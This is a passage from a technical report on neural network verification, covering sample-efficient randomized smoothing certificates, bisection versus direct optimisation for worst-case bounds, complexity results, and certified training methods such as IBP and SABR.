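The test saves samples on images whose p is far from the threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The next table uses a classical formula by Abraham Wald to calculate the average number of samples for the example with σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5. The formula is for an ideal test that is given the true p in advance and only has to distinguish it from 0.841, with both error rates at 0.001, so a real test needs more samples than the table shows.

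| True p | True value of σΦ⁻¹(p) | Samples, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | about 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | about 120 |
| 0.85 | 0.518 | about 24,000 |
| 0.842 | 0.501 | about 4.3 million |

In the last row, a sequential test would use far more than 100,000 samples, so asking a yes-or-no question saves no samples. The usual procedure would also almost always fail to certify radius 0.5 for this image, but it would stop and return a slightly smaller radius. A practical sequential test needs a limit on the number of samples and a third verdict, "unknown".

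*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this third verdict into a test for deep learning compilers, which translate networks into faster code. The test returns "yes" if the probability that the original and compiled networks disagree is at most θ, and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between the two values, either answer counts as an error, so the test should abstain. With θ = 0.001, it gave 817 acceptances, 4 rejections and 19 inconclusive results. In separate searches for the largest tested radius that passes, an older method that runs a family of interval tests needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples.

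These verdicts only concern random perturbations. Even at a probability of 0.001, a harmful input can still exist, and an attacker could find it. In smoothing, by contrast, the probability p implies a guarantee for every change within the radius, because the smoothed classifier's answer is a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

### Estimating a radius with fewer samples

A user who wants a radius for each image can also accept a looser estimate. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, keep the usual procedure and reduce the number of samples, n. If p is spread over values above 0.8, they estimate that the average radius shrinks to a fraction

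1 − 1.64z/√n

of its ideal value, where z is about 3.09 for α = 0.001. This predicts a loss of 16% with 1,000 samples and about half with 100.

The prediction fits CIFAR-10 well. With σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.501 with 10,000 samples, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. It is less reliable on ImageNet, where cutting the samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 18% at σ = 0.5 and 30% at σ = 0.25. These smaller estimates are still valid at the same confidence level. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also estimates radii, but uses confidence sequences based on betting.

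Two methods from 2026 need almost no noisy copies, but their guarantees are weaker. Lin and colleagues approximate most of the network by a linear function around the input and use this to build a simple probability distribution over the classes. They sample from that distribution and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, in 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for approximation error.

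Their results suggest this second error is large. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling certified 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, while the approximation certified 81.1%. Direct sampling used 100,000 copies, so sampling error cannot explain the gap of 80 percentage points. The approximate radii can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues define.

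In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict p from the clean image. They compare its predictions with sampled values on held-out images and choose an offset to subtract from every prediction. A new image then needs only one run of the second network. Preparing it on CIFAR-10 took the equivalent of about 500 million runs, so the method saves computation only after about 50,000 images if the alternative is 10,000 samples per image, or about 250,000 if the alternative is a sequential test that averages 2,000.

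The main results allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. At a failure rate of 1%, the average offset is 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, which pushes every prediction below 1/2 and leaves no positive radius. Yet the reported certified accuracy is the same at every failure rate, so it doesn't account for the offset and is little evidence about the calibrated method. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and an attacker can break that assumption by submitting an altered image. The usual guarantee doesn't need this assumption because it holds for each input separately.

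Park and colleagues also test an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček's. Their version checks the votes up to ten times and then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, without the correction that makes early stopping safe.

### What a single verdict leaves out

Researchers usually plot certified accuracy against radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, choosing the best σ for each radius. A test at radius 0.5 gives only the first figure, so it can't distinguish a classifier whose certified accuracy falls sharply at 0.6 from one that is still useful at 2.

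A confidence sequence can test any number of radii on the same votes without increasing the error rate, whereas a deterministic verifier would have to solve a new problem for each radius. The sequence's lower bound on p also gives a valid radius at any time. But if the program stops as soon as it can certify the requested radius, the bound usually gives a radius only slightly larger than that. More samples are needed to find out how much larger the true radius is.

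A "no" is also weaker than the verdict "violated" from earlier sections. It means that p is too low for this formula, and it doesn't supply a counterexample. The formula treats all the other classes as a single rival, so it certifies nothing when p is 1/2 or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the two-class formula,

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is the probability of the runner-up, can still give a positive radius. If p = 0.45 and no other class exceeds 0.05, for example, the radius is 0.76σ. In one of Voráček's experiments, this formula raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. It requires a bound on q as well, so the two bounds have to share α.

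### A statistical guarantee about the vote

The certificate can be wrong even if the program has no bugs and makes no rounding errors. With α = 0.001, someone who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates, with no indication of which ones. Lowering α takes relatively few extra samples, since the number needed grows only with log(1/α). In the example with unanimous votes, an error rate of one in a million would need 80 samples instead of 40.

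The certificate also doesn't cover the base classifier on its own because, as *Position* (2025) explains, smoothing turns the model into a new classifier and certifies that one. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network has no guarantee from the certificate. The smoothed classifier must run the network many times for every prediction, and it sometimes returns no answer. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples per image and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain more often by choosing a change within the certified radius that leaves the winning class only just ahead.

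The votes must also come from the classifier that the theorem describes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines released code for a method called AuditVotes, which discards low-confidence predictions before counting. The code then divides by the number of votes it kept and puts the resulting bound into the usual formula. Suppose the filter keeps half the copies and 98% of those vote for one class. Ignoring sampling error, the code would report a radius of 2.05σ. But a change to the input can also alter which copies the filter keeps, so the calculation should include the discarded ones. The class then has 49% of all the copies and any rival has at most 1%, so the two-class formula gives a radius of only 1.15σ.

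## Finding the worst case by repeated yes-or-no questions

Estimating the largest safe radius of a smoothed classifier takes more samples than testing one radius. Exact verification also involves a choice between computing a number and getting a yes-or-no answer, and some tasks need the number. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*. An engineer may want to know how far small errors in a camera image could turn a car's steering wheel, or how small a change to an image could make a network mistake a person for a stop sign. The first number is the largest output over a fixed set of inputs. The second is the minimum adversarial change, the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong decision.

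Loose bounds are often useless for such tasks. If a verifier shows only that the steering angle stays between −40 and 80 degrees, the engineer can guarantee very little about the car. But running a yes-or-no verifier repeatedly can still produce a precise number.

### Bisection

The network in the first section has output y = −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), with s between −4 and 4. Interval arithmetic shows that the minimum of y lies between −8 and 0. A search for the minimum to within 0.1 starts by asking the verifier whether y ≥ −4 for every allowed input, since −4 is the middle of the range. The property holds, so the minimum is between −4 and 0. The next property, y ≥ −2, is violated, so the minimum is between −4 and −2. Five more questions, at −3, −3.5, −3.75, −3.875 and −3.9375, also return "violated" and narrow the range to between −4 and −3.9375.

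Each yes-or-no question halves the range that contains the worst-case value. If the range starts with a width of 8, six questions reduce it to 0.125, so a precision of 0.1 takes seven. Each further decimal digit takes three or four more questions.

A counterexample often gives more information than the verdict alone. If the verifier refutes y ≥ −2 with the input (2, 1.5), where y = −3.5, the questions at −3 and −3.5 are unnecessary. An attack can reduce the number of questions further. If it finds the input (2, 2), where y = −4, the verifier needs only one question, because proving that y ≥ −4.1 shows that the minimum lies between −4.1 and −4.

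Checking the final range requires only a proof of the last property that held and the counterexample with the lowest output. The proof matters because bisection cannot correct a false "holds" answer. If the verifier wrongly reported that y ≥ −3, the search would never test a bound below −3 again.

Bisection also finds the minimum adversarial change, because a network that is robust to all changes up to some size is also robust to all smaller ones. The verifier tests one radius, and the search then tries a larger or smaller one depending on the answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes this use of Reluplex, but reports that it was infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. With an incomplete verifier, the same search finds the largest radius the verifier can certify, which may be well below the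 true minimum change.

A search over the output can reuse the limits l and u on each hidden unit for every question, because the set of inputs stays the same. A search over the radius changes the set of inputs with each question. Limits computed for a large radius remain valid for a smaller one, though they are looser than necessary, but limits computed for a small radius cannot be reused for a larger one.

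### Why questions near the true value are often hardest

A verifier with loose bounds can still prove a property that holds by a wide margin. For example, interval arithmetic on the two-ReLU network can prove y ≥ −8 without splitting the input ranges, but it needs one split to prove y ≥ −6 and three to prove y ≥ −4. The verifier can discard a part of the search only when the error in its bound is smaller than the distance between the threshold and the worst output in that part. As the threshold approaches the true minimum, the parts near the worst input have to become smaller.

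False properties with thresholds just above the minimum can be hard too, because few inputs violate them. Inputs that violate y ≥ −2 fill a quarter of the input square, while those that violate y ≥ −3.9 fill about 0.06% of it, in two opposite corners.

The main evidence for this pattern comes from two small experiments on margins, by Bunel and colleagues and by Ehlers, described in the section on aircraft networks. The pattern has exceptions. The triangle relaxation is exact on the two-ReLU network, so it proves y ≥ −4 as easily as y ≥ −8. Gradient attacks may also find a small violating region easily if the gradient leads towards it.

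Bisection moves towards the true value, so its last questions are usually the slowest. To locate a minimum of −4 within 0.1, an optimiser also has to prove that y never falls below about −4.1, but it can do so without starting a new search for every threshold.

### Building optimisation into a verifier

Strong and colleagues describe how to turn existing verifiers into optimisers that find the exact value in one search. The change depends on how the verifier works.

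Some verifiers compute the exact set of possible outputs as a collection of flat-sided pieces. To check a property with several inequalities, they solve a linear program for each inequality on each piece. Finding a maximum takes only one linear program per piece, so optimising can sometimes be less work than verifying. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, which slows both tasks.

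Mixed-integer verifiers need very little change to find the worst case, because they already encode the network exactly and have a solver search for any point that violates the property. To find the largest output, the user removes the violation constraint and maximises the output. To find the minimum adversarial change, the user keeps the violation constraint and minimises the distance from the original input.

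Verifiers that split the problem become the exact form of branch and bound described earlier. Strong and colleagues built this into Marabou and called the result MarabouOpt.

1. It solves a linear program that maximises the objective over a relaxation, where Marabou would only look for a feasible point.
2. If the result is lower than the best value found so far, it discards the part.
3. Otherwise it checks whether the solution satisfies every ReLU. If so, this is the true maximum for the part, and the program records it.
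4. If not, it fixes an undecided ReLU in each of its two phases and continues with both.

Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the linear program is exact, so the search must end. On the two-ReLU network, minimising y takes three linear programs. The first gives −8, with both ReLUs at 4, a combination no input can produce. After a split on the sign of s, the other two each give an exact minimum of −4, at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). The search finds the exact answer, while seven rounds of bisection only narrow it to a range.

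### MarabouOpt against bisection

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MarabouBin and MIPVerify on four sets of problems, allowing two hours on one processor for each problem. MarabouBin runs bisection with the ordinary Marabou until the range is narrower than 0.0001. MIPVerify is a mixed-integer optimiser.

- For the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 180 problems ask for the largest amount by which the expected advice's score can exceed that of another piece of advice. The lowest score wins, so a positive answer means that the network can give the wrong advice.
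- On the same networks, 225 problems ask for the smallest change to a single input that produces a given unwanted output.
- TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The 180 problems, on three networks with 32 to 128 ReLUs, ask for the largest distance from the centre line that the network can report.
- For four MNIST digit classifiers with 10 or 20 layers, 200 problems ask for the smallest change that makes the network choose a given wrong digit. The search covers changes of up to 0.05 per pixel.

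The table gives the number of problems each program solved and, in brackets, its average time in seconds on those problems.

| Program | Aircraft, largest output (180) | Aircraft, smallest change (225) | Taxiway, largest output (180) | MNIST, smallest change (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarabouBin | 82 (1,310) | 123 (4,103) | 120 (169) | 29 (1,838) |
| MarabouOpt | 97 (638) | 174 (1,301) | 126 (49) | 14 (944) |
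| MIPVerify | 90 (13) | 138 (2,178) | 180 (18) | 61 (1,625) |

The averages cover different problems for each program, so they are not directly comparable. But on the first three sets, MarabouOpt solved more problems than bisection and took less time in total, so repeating the search clearly slowed bisection there. On the aircraft networks' smallest-change problems, for example, MarabouOpt solved 51 more in less than half the time.

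Bisection did better on MNIST, where it solved twice as many problems. Strong and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for further study. One possible reason is that MarabouOpt starts with the full radius of 0.05, while MarabouBin starts in the middle. If MarabouBin finds a harmful change there, it never has to examine the larger radii, where more ReLUs are unstable and the relaxation is looser. Across the whole experiment, three problems were solved only by bisection. All three involved finding a smallest change, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

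MIPVerify solved the most problems, 469 of 785, compared with 411 for MarabouOpt and 354 for MarabouBin. MIPVerify alone solved 86 problems, and MarabouOpt alone solved 36. So the choice of solver mattered at least as much as the choice between bisection and direct optimisation. All of these programs are now old. The Marabou version tested used one processor core and lacked the DeepPoly bounds that its developers added later.

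The exact values also show differences in robustness that a test at a single radius would miss. On the smallest MNIST network, a change of 0.001 per pixel was enough to make the network misclassify one image as a 1, while another image needed a change of 0.048 to be misclassified as a 7. A test at 0.05 would have found both images vulnerable.

The team also ran three gradient-based attacks on the problems of finding a largest output. The attacks' median times were all below 0.4 seconds. Their answers were often close to the true maximum, but some fell far short. An attack is therefore a good way to choose the first threshold, as long as a verifier checks the result.

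### The optimisation mode of α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN is a newer tool with a built-in optimiser. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it can return a verdict, compute lower and upper bounds on an output, or search for the input that minimises or maximises an objective.

The tool minimises a function by branch and bound, as MarabouOpt does, but splits the input box. Bound propagation gives a lower bound for each part, and a gradient attack searches for inputs that give low values.

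The optimality gap is the difference between the best value reached and the lowest bound among the remaining parts. If the best input found gives y = −3.98 and the lowest remaining bound is −4.05, the true minimum lies between them and the gap is 0.07. The search stops when it has used up its computation budget, not at a fixed gap. A small gap at that point certifies that the answer is nearly optimal, but with a large gap it may or may not be. With bisection, the user chooses the precision in advance, but the running time is uncertain.

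The examples in the tutorial print the best value found and the input that produces it, which is enough for someone who wants a good control action. A safety guarantee needs a lower bound on the true minimum, which the bound mode returns directly. The best value found is only an upper bound on that minimum, so finding an input with y = −3.98 does not prove that y never falls below −4.05.

### Numbers and verdicts in control

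Control engineers need both yes-or-no certificates and optimised bounds. To predict where a system could be after one time step, they compute bounds on its next state over all possible current states. Those bounds become the set of inputs for the following step. A loose bound at one step makes every later prediction looser, so tight bounds matter even when there is no threshold to check.

Proving that a system is stable is a yes-or-no task. The usual method needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The method considers all the states in a box where V is below some number ρ. If each step from such a state stays inside the box and reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the system will settle at the target from any of them. Li and colleagues express this condition as a property that α,β-CROWN can verify.

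Proving the condition for a larger ρ guarantees stability from more starting states. If the condition holds for one ρ, it also holds for every smaller one. Bisection can therefore find the largest ρ for which the verifier can prove the condition, just as it finds a largest safe radius.

An example from power systems shows that one bound can serve both purposes. In *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025) study how to set generation and demand across an electricity grid to maximise the market surplus. This surplus is the value to customers minus the cost of generation and penalties for violations such as overloaded lines, including overloads that would follow the failure of a single line. The model contains no trained network but uses the same operations as one, so interval arithmetic can bound the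 maximum surplus.

On small grids, the gap between these bounds and the optimum averaged less than 4%, and the method could handle a grid with 8,316 connection points. A negative upper bound on the surplus proves that every possible schedule loses money, without further optimisation. If the bound is positive, it still limits how much a better schedule could gain.

### How hard it is to decide

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by how the running time grows with problem size. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is in NP because a counterexample is such evidence. The problem is also NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most experts consider impossible. The opposite question, whether the network has no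 violation, is coNP-complete.

These results hold even for very simple networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output can produce a positive value. Earlier proofs needed either many outputs or many layers.

Their proof turns a puzzle about graphs into a network. Each connection in the graph has a weight, which may be negative. The puzzle is to divide the points into two groups so that the connections between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per point, and its output is

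Σ wᵢⱼ (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between points i and j. The two ReLUs add up to the absolute difference between xᵢ and xⱼ, just as in the two-ReLU example. If the points in one group get the value 1 and the others get 0, the output is exactly the total weight between the groups. For three points with weights w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = −2 and w₂₃ = −2, putting the first point on its own gives 3 − 2 = 1, so a positive output exists. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that fractional inputs cannot produce a positive output unless some division into two groups does.

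Restricting the inputs to a small box does not make the problem easier. This network has no added constants, so halving all its inputs halves its output. If any input gives a positive output, so do inputs arbitrarily close to the origin.

Verifying a Lyapunov function can be as hard. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove that the task is coNP-complete when the function is a ReLU network. Their verifier divides the states into regions where the network is linear and checks these regions in parallel.

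### When optimising is only polynomially harder

Bisection limits how much harder it is to find an exact maximum than to answer one yes-or-no question. The argument assumes that the weights and input limits are fractions and that the verifier always answers correctly.

A ReLU network is linear on each region where no unit changes phase, so the maximum over a region can be found by solving a linear program. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the size of this program grows only polynomially with the size of the network's description. The maximum is therefore a fraction whose denominator is at most some number D with polynomially many digits.

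Two different fractions with denominators of at most D are at least 1/D² apart. Once bisection has narrowed the range to less than 1/D², only one possible answer remains, and a standard algorithm can find it. If the starting range has width W, this takes about

log₂(W) + 2 log₂(D)

questions, which is polynomial in the size of the problem. An efficient verifier would therefore give an efficient exact optimiser.

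In the two-ReLU example, the lowest output in each region occurs at a corner with whole-number coordinates, so the minimum of y is a whole number. Four questions narrow the range from [−8, 0] to [−4, −3.5]. The only whole number in that range is −4, so the minimum is exactly −4.

For a large network, D can have a huge number of digits, and the last thresholds would differ by far less than the rounding error of any ordinary verifier. Practical searches therefore stop at a tolerance such as 0.0001. The argument shows that optimising is roughly as hard as deciding, but it is not a practical method for a real network.

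### Why a rough estimate can be just as hard

Estimating the largest violation to within a fixed factor, even a factor of a million, is in the worst case no easier than computing it exactly. The largest value of ReLU(violation) is zero if the property holds and positive if it fails. An estimate within any fixed factor of that value must be zero when the value is zero and positive when it is positive, so the estimate is enough to decide whether the property holds.

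The choice of zero matters. Froese and colleagues build a network from a puzzle that requires picking one point from each of k groups so that every two chosen points are connected. The network has k inputs, one per group, and its output rises in narrow spikes where an input matches a point or a pair of inputs matches a connection. With three groups, its maximum is 6 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 5 if it does not.

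This maximum is always at least 3, so a guess of 6 is within a factor of two without any computation. But if the property is that the output never exceeds 5, the largest violation is either 1 or at most 0, and estimating it within any factor would solve the puzzle. Estimating the maximum output with an error below 0.5 would also solve it, so bisection to a tolerance of 0.1 is hard on these networks too.

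Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. An exact algorithm can go through all the linear regions and solve a linear program on each. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n units per layer, its running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial, which is polynomial if both d and h are fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to d for any algorithm, if a widely believed conjecture about satisfiability problems is true. This holds for estimates within any factor as well as for exact values. If the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether the network can produce a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input.

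The minimum adversarial change needs a different argument because it is normally positive, so its sign is uninformative. Weng and colleagues measure a change by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n for networks with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

### Worst cases and running times

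These theorems all concern the hardest networks of each size, which their proofs build from puzzles. Trained networks may be much easier to verify. Weng and colleagues' fast method is not guaranteed to come within any fixed factor of the exact minimum change, but on small networks its bounds were within a factor of two to three of it.

The aircraft networks have 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the formula for going through every linear region gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Even so, MarabouOpt found the exact maximum in 97 of 180 problems, each within two hours on one processor core. α,β-CROWN settled every yes-or-no problem on these networks in the 2026 competition.

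The theorems also ignore polynomial factors, which can determine whether a method is usable. In theory, answering seventeen questions is as hard as answering one, but if a verifier takes two hours per question, seventeen questions take 34 hours.

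## Training networks with robustness bounds

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on how its developers trained it. Certified training minimises a loss that includes bounds on the violation, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. Each training step needs a numerical bound, because a yes-or-no verdict would not show which way to change the weights. In the 22-CPU-year experiment, the verifiers proved far more about the networks trained this way than about the others.

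### Why a verdict gives no gradient

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. The loss measures how badly the network does on some examples. At each step the program calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

Consider a network with inputs x1 between 0.2 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.5, a box of radius 0.2 around the point (0.4, 0.3). The true class scores ReLU(x1 + x2) and the only rival scores w·ReLU(x1 − x2), where w is a weight that training can change. The violation is

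w·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2).

The property holds for every w from 0 to 1.4 and fails above that. At w = 2 the verdict is "violated", and it stays "violated" if w changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The worst-case violation near w = 2 is 0.5w − 0.7. Lowering w by 0.1 reduces this violation by 0.05, so its gradient gives the direction in which to change w even though the property still fails.

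Computing v* exactly for every image at every step would take far too long. Certified training uses a bound instead.

### Interval bound propagation as a loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the interval arithmetic of the first section, arranged so that it runs quickly during training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

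centre = Wμ + b and radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

In the example the centre is (0.4, 0.3) and both radii are 0.2.

1. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 0.7 and radius 0.4, so it lies in [0.3, 1.1]. The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.1 and radius 0.4, so it lies in [−0.3, 0.5].
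2. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0.3, 1.1] and [0, 0.5].
3. The violation is therefore at most 0.5w − 0.3.

At w = 1 this bound is 0.2, while the true worst case is −0.2. IBP cannot prove the property there, but its bound still has a useful gradient. If training lowers w to 0.6, the bound reaches zero and IBP proves the property.

To turn such bounds into a loss, start from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If vⱼ is the violation for rival class j, the cross-entropy is

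ln(1 + Σ exp(vⱼ)).

This increases with every vⱼ. Now replace each vⱼ with an upper bound uⱼ that holds over the whole perturbation set. The result,

ln(1 + Σ exp(uⱼ)),

is at least as large as the ordinary loss at any allowed input. It is the certified loss, and minimising it pushes all the bounds down. With w = 1 in the example, the ordinary loss is 0.44 at the centre and 0.60 at the worst input, and the certified loss is 0.80.

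Lowering w also lowers the rival's score on images that belong to the rival class, so the network may misclassify more of them. Certified training usually reduces standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

### Training makes the loose bound tighter

IBP proves very little about networks trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues found that training against it directly was unstable, so they started with a perturbation size of zero and raised it gradually. They also began with the ordinary loss and moved towards an equal mix of that loss and the one computed from the IBP bounds.

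On the resulting networks, IBP bounded the robust error nearly as tightly as a mixed-integer solver. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver's upper bound was 8.05% and IBP's was 8.21%. The best earlier result was 19.32%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the solver's bound was 67.96% and IBP's was 68.44%. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where the solver gave 49.98% and IBP gave 55.88%.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, counted unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks, using IBP to bound each unit. Over an average perturbation set, 65.5% of the units were unstable after adversarial training, compared with only 1.2% after IBP training. This reduction removes most of the error from relaxing ReLUs. But the IBP-trained network also had fewer active units on ordinary inputs, and Müller and colleagues argue that IBP restricts networks more than robustness requires.

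### When tighter bounds train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) used five relaxations to test whether tighter ones train better networks, as one might expect because they should restrict the network less. Two of the five have not yet appeared in this report. hBox keeps exact linear relations between layers but encloses each unstable ReLU in an interval, and CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden units and CROWN for the output.

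The table gives the percentage of test images certified after training. Each network was trained and certified with the same relaxation. The perturbation size was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation certified on one ordinary MNIST network as ε grew.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional | Continuous | Sensitive to weights |
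|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 | yes | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 | no | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 | no | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 | yes | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory | no | yes |

IBP has the loosest bounds but gave the best results in five of the six comparisons in the full experiment. CROWN-IBP was narrowly better in the other.

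On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Since the bounds themselves are not at fault, gradient training must be finding worse weights with hBox, for which the researchers propose two reasons.

Some bounds jump as the weights change. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, and suppose training needs a high lower bound on it. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. When w is at or below zero, CROWN uses slope 0 for its lower line and also gets 1. When w is above zero, it uses slope 1, and the bound drops to w. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so an optimiser can't use it to avoid the drop.

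The second reason is sensitivity. CROWN and DeepZ use the upper edge of the triangle, whose slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights of all earlier layers. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ, the output bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, the theoretical limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000. A high degree allows many local optima where training can get stuck. The IBP bound, by contrast, is piecewise linear in δ.

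IBP is the only relaxation in the table without either problem, but five cases are too few to prove the explanation. A more controlled experiment supports the part about jumps. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount before every ReLU, and the trained MNIST network reached 80.0%. They then made the amount of widening jump as the intervals moved, without exceeding the fixed amount, so these bounds were tighter. The network reached 81.8% with few jumps, but with a thousand times as many it averaged 57.0% over four runs that varied widely.

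If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help training with tighter relaxations. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) average the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens small dips. In one comparison, smoothing raised certified accuracy from 90.0% to 91.9% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically equivalent to CROWN, but lowered it from 91.2% to 90.5% with IBP. DeepPoly, the tighter relaxation, therefore beat IBP's best result, but by only 0.7 points. The amount of smoothing must be chosen carefully, because too much flattens the loss almost completely.

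Relaxations that link several units might eventually help more. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a ReLU network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, which is not true of the triangle relaxation. They suggest training methods designed to find such networks.

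### Training on values that are not valid bounds

Most recent methods keep IBP but apply it less strictly. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, first attacks the network to find a harmful input. It draws a small box around that input, moves the box inside the perturbation set if necessary, and runs IBP only on that box. λ is the ratio of the small box's radius to the perturbation set's radius. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

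In the example with w = 1, suppose the attack finds the worst input, (0.6, 0.1). With λ = 1/4, the small box has centre (0.55, 0.15) and radius 0.05, and IBP gives −0.1. This is much closer to the true worst case of −0.2 than the full bound of 0.2. But if the attack had stopped at (0.4, 0.3), the result would have been −0.4, which is not a valid bound because it is below the true worst case.

This is acceptable in training because nobody uses the value as a proof, though it would be a serious fault in a verifier. A separate verifier checks the finished network, and only that verifier has to be sound. Training needs a value that changes usefully with the weights, which need not be the optimum or, with SABR, even a bound.

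For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% standard accuracy and 62.8% verified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP. The proofs required a branch-and-bound verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that IBP could verify fell quickly. The share that branch and bound could verify rose at first, because the networks had become more accurate, but fell once λ was too small. Networks can therefore be trained with a weaker restriction if a stronger verifier is used afterwards.

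De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that an even simpler method works about as well. An expressive loss, in their definition, moves continuously from the loss on an attacked image to the certified loss as a parameter α goes from 0 to 1. SABR has this property. So does MTL-IBP, which just averages the two:

(1 − α)(loss on the attacked image) + α(certified loss).

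The best α depended on the perturbation size. For CIFAR-10, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, which gave the certified loss very little weight, and about 0.5 at 8/255.

They also tested whether a loss closer to the true worst case trains a better network. To estimate the worst case, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 validation images. They didn't let it stop once it had proved a property, because they needed the tightest bound they could get. The network with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss was often not the one whose training loss came closest to this estimate. The best networks came from losses above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because the estimate is an upper bound, the losses at 8/255 may not have been below the true worst case. The losses at 2/255 were above the true worst case, so that result shows that a more accurate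 loss can train a worse network.

### Learning from robust teachers

Verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, but these networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) uses adversarially trained networks as teachers. The method, CC-Dist, trains a student network with an expressive loss and penalises differences between the values in the student's last hidden layer and those in the teacher's.

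For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher had a standard accuracy of 88.2%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Its student had a standard accuracy of 81.6% and a verified accuracy of 64.4% on the same 500 images. Over six runs, adding the teacher raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and verified accuracy by 0.9.

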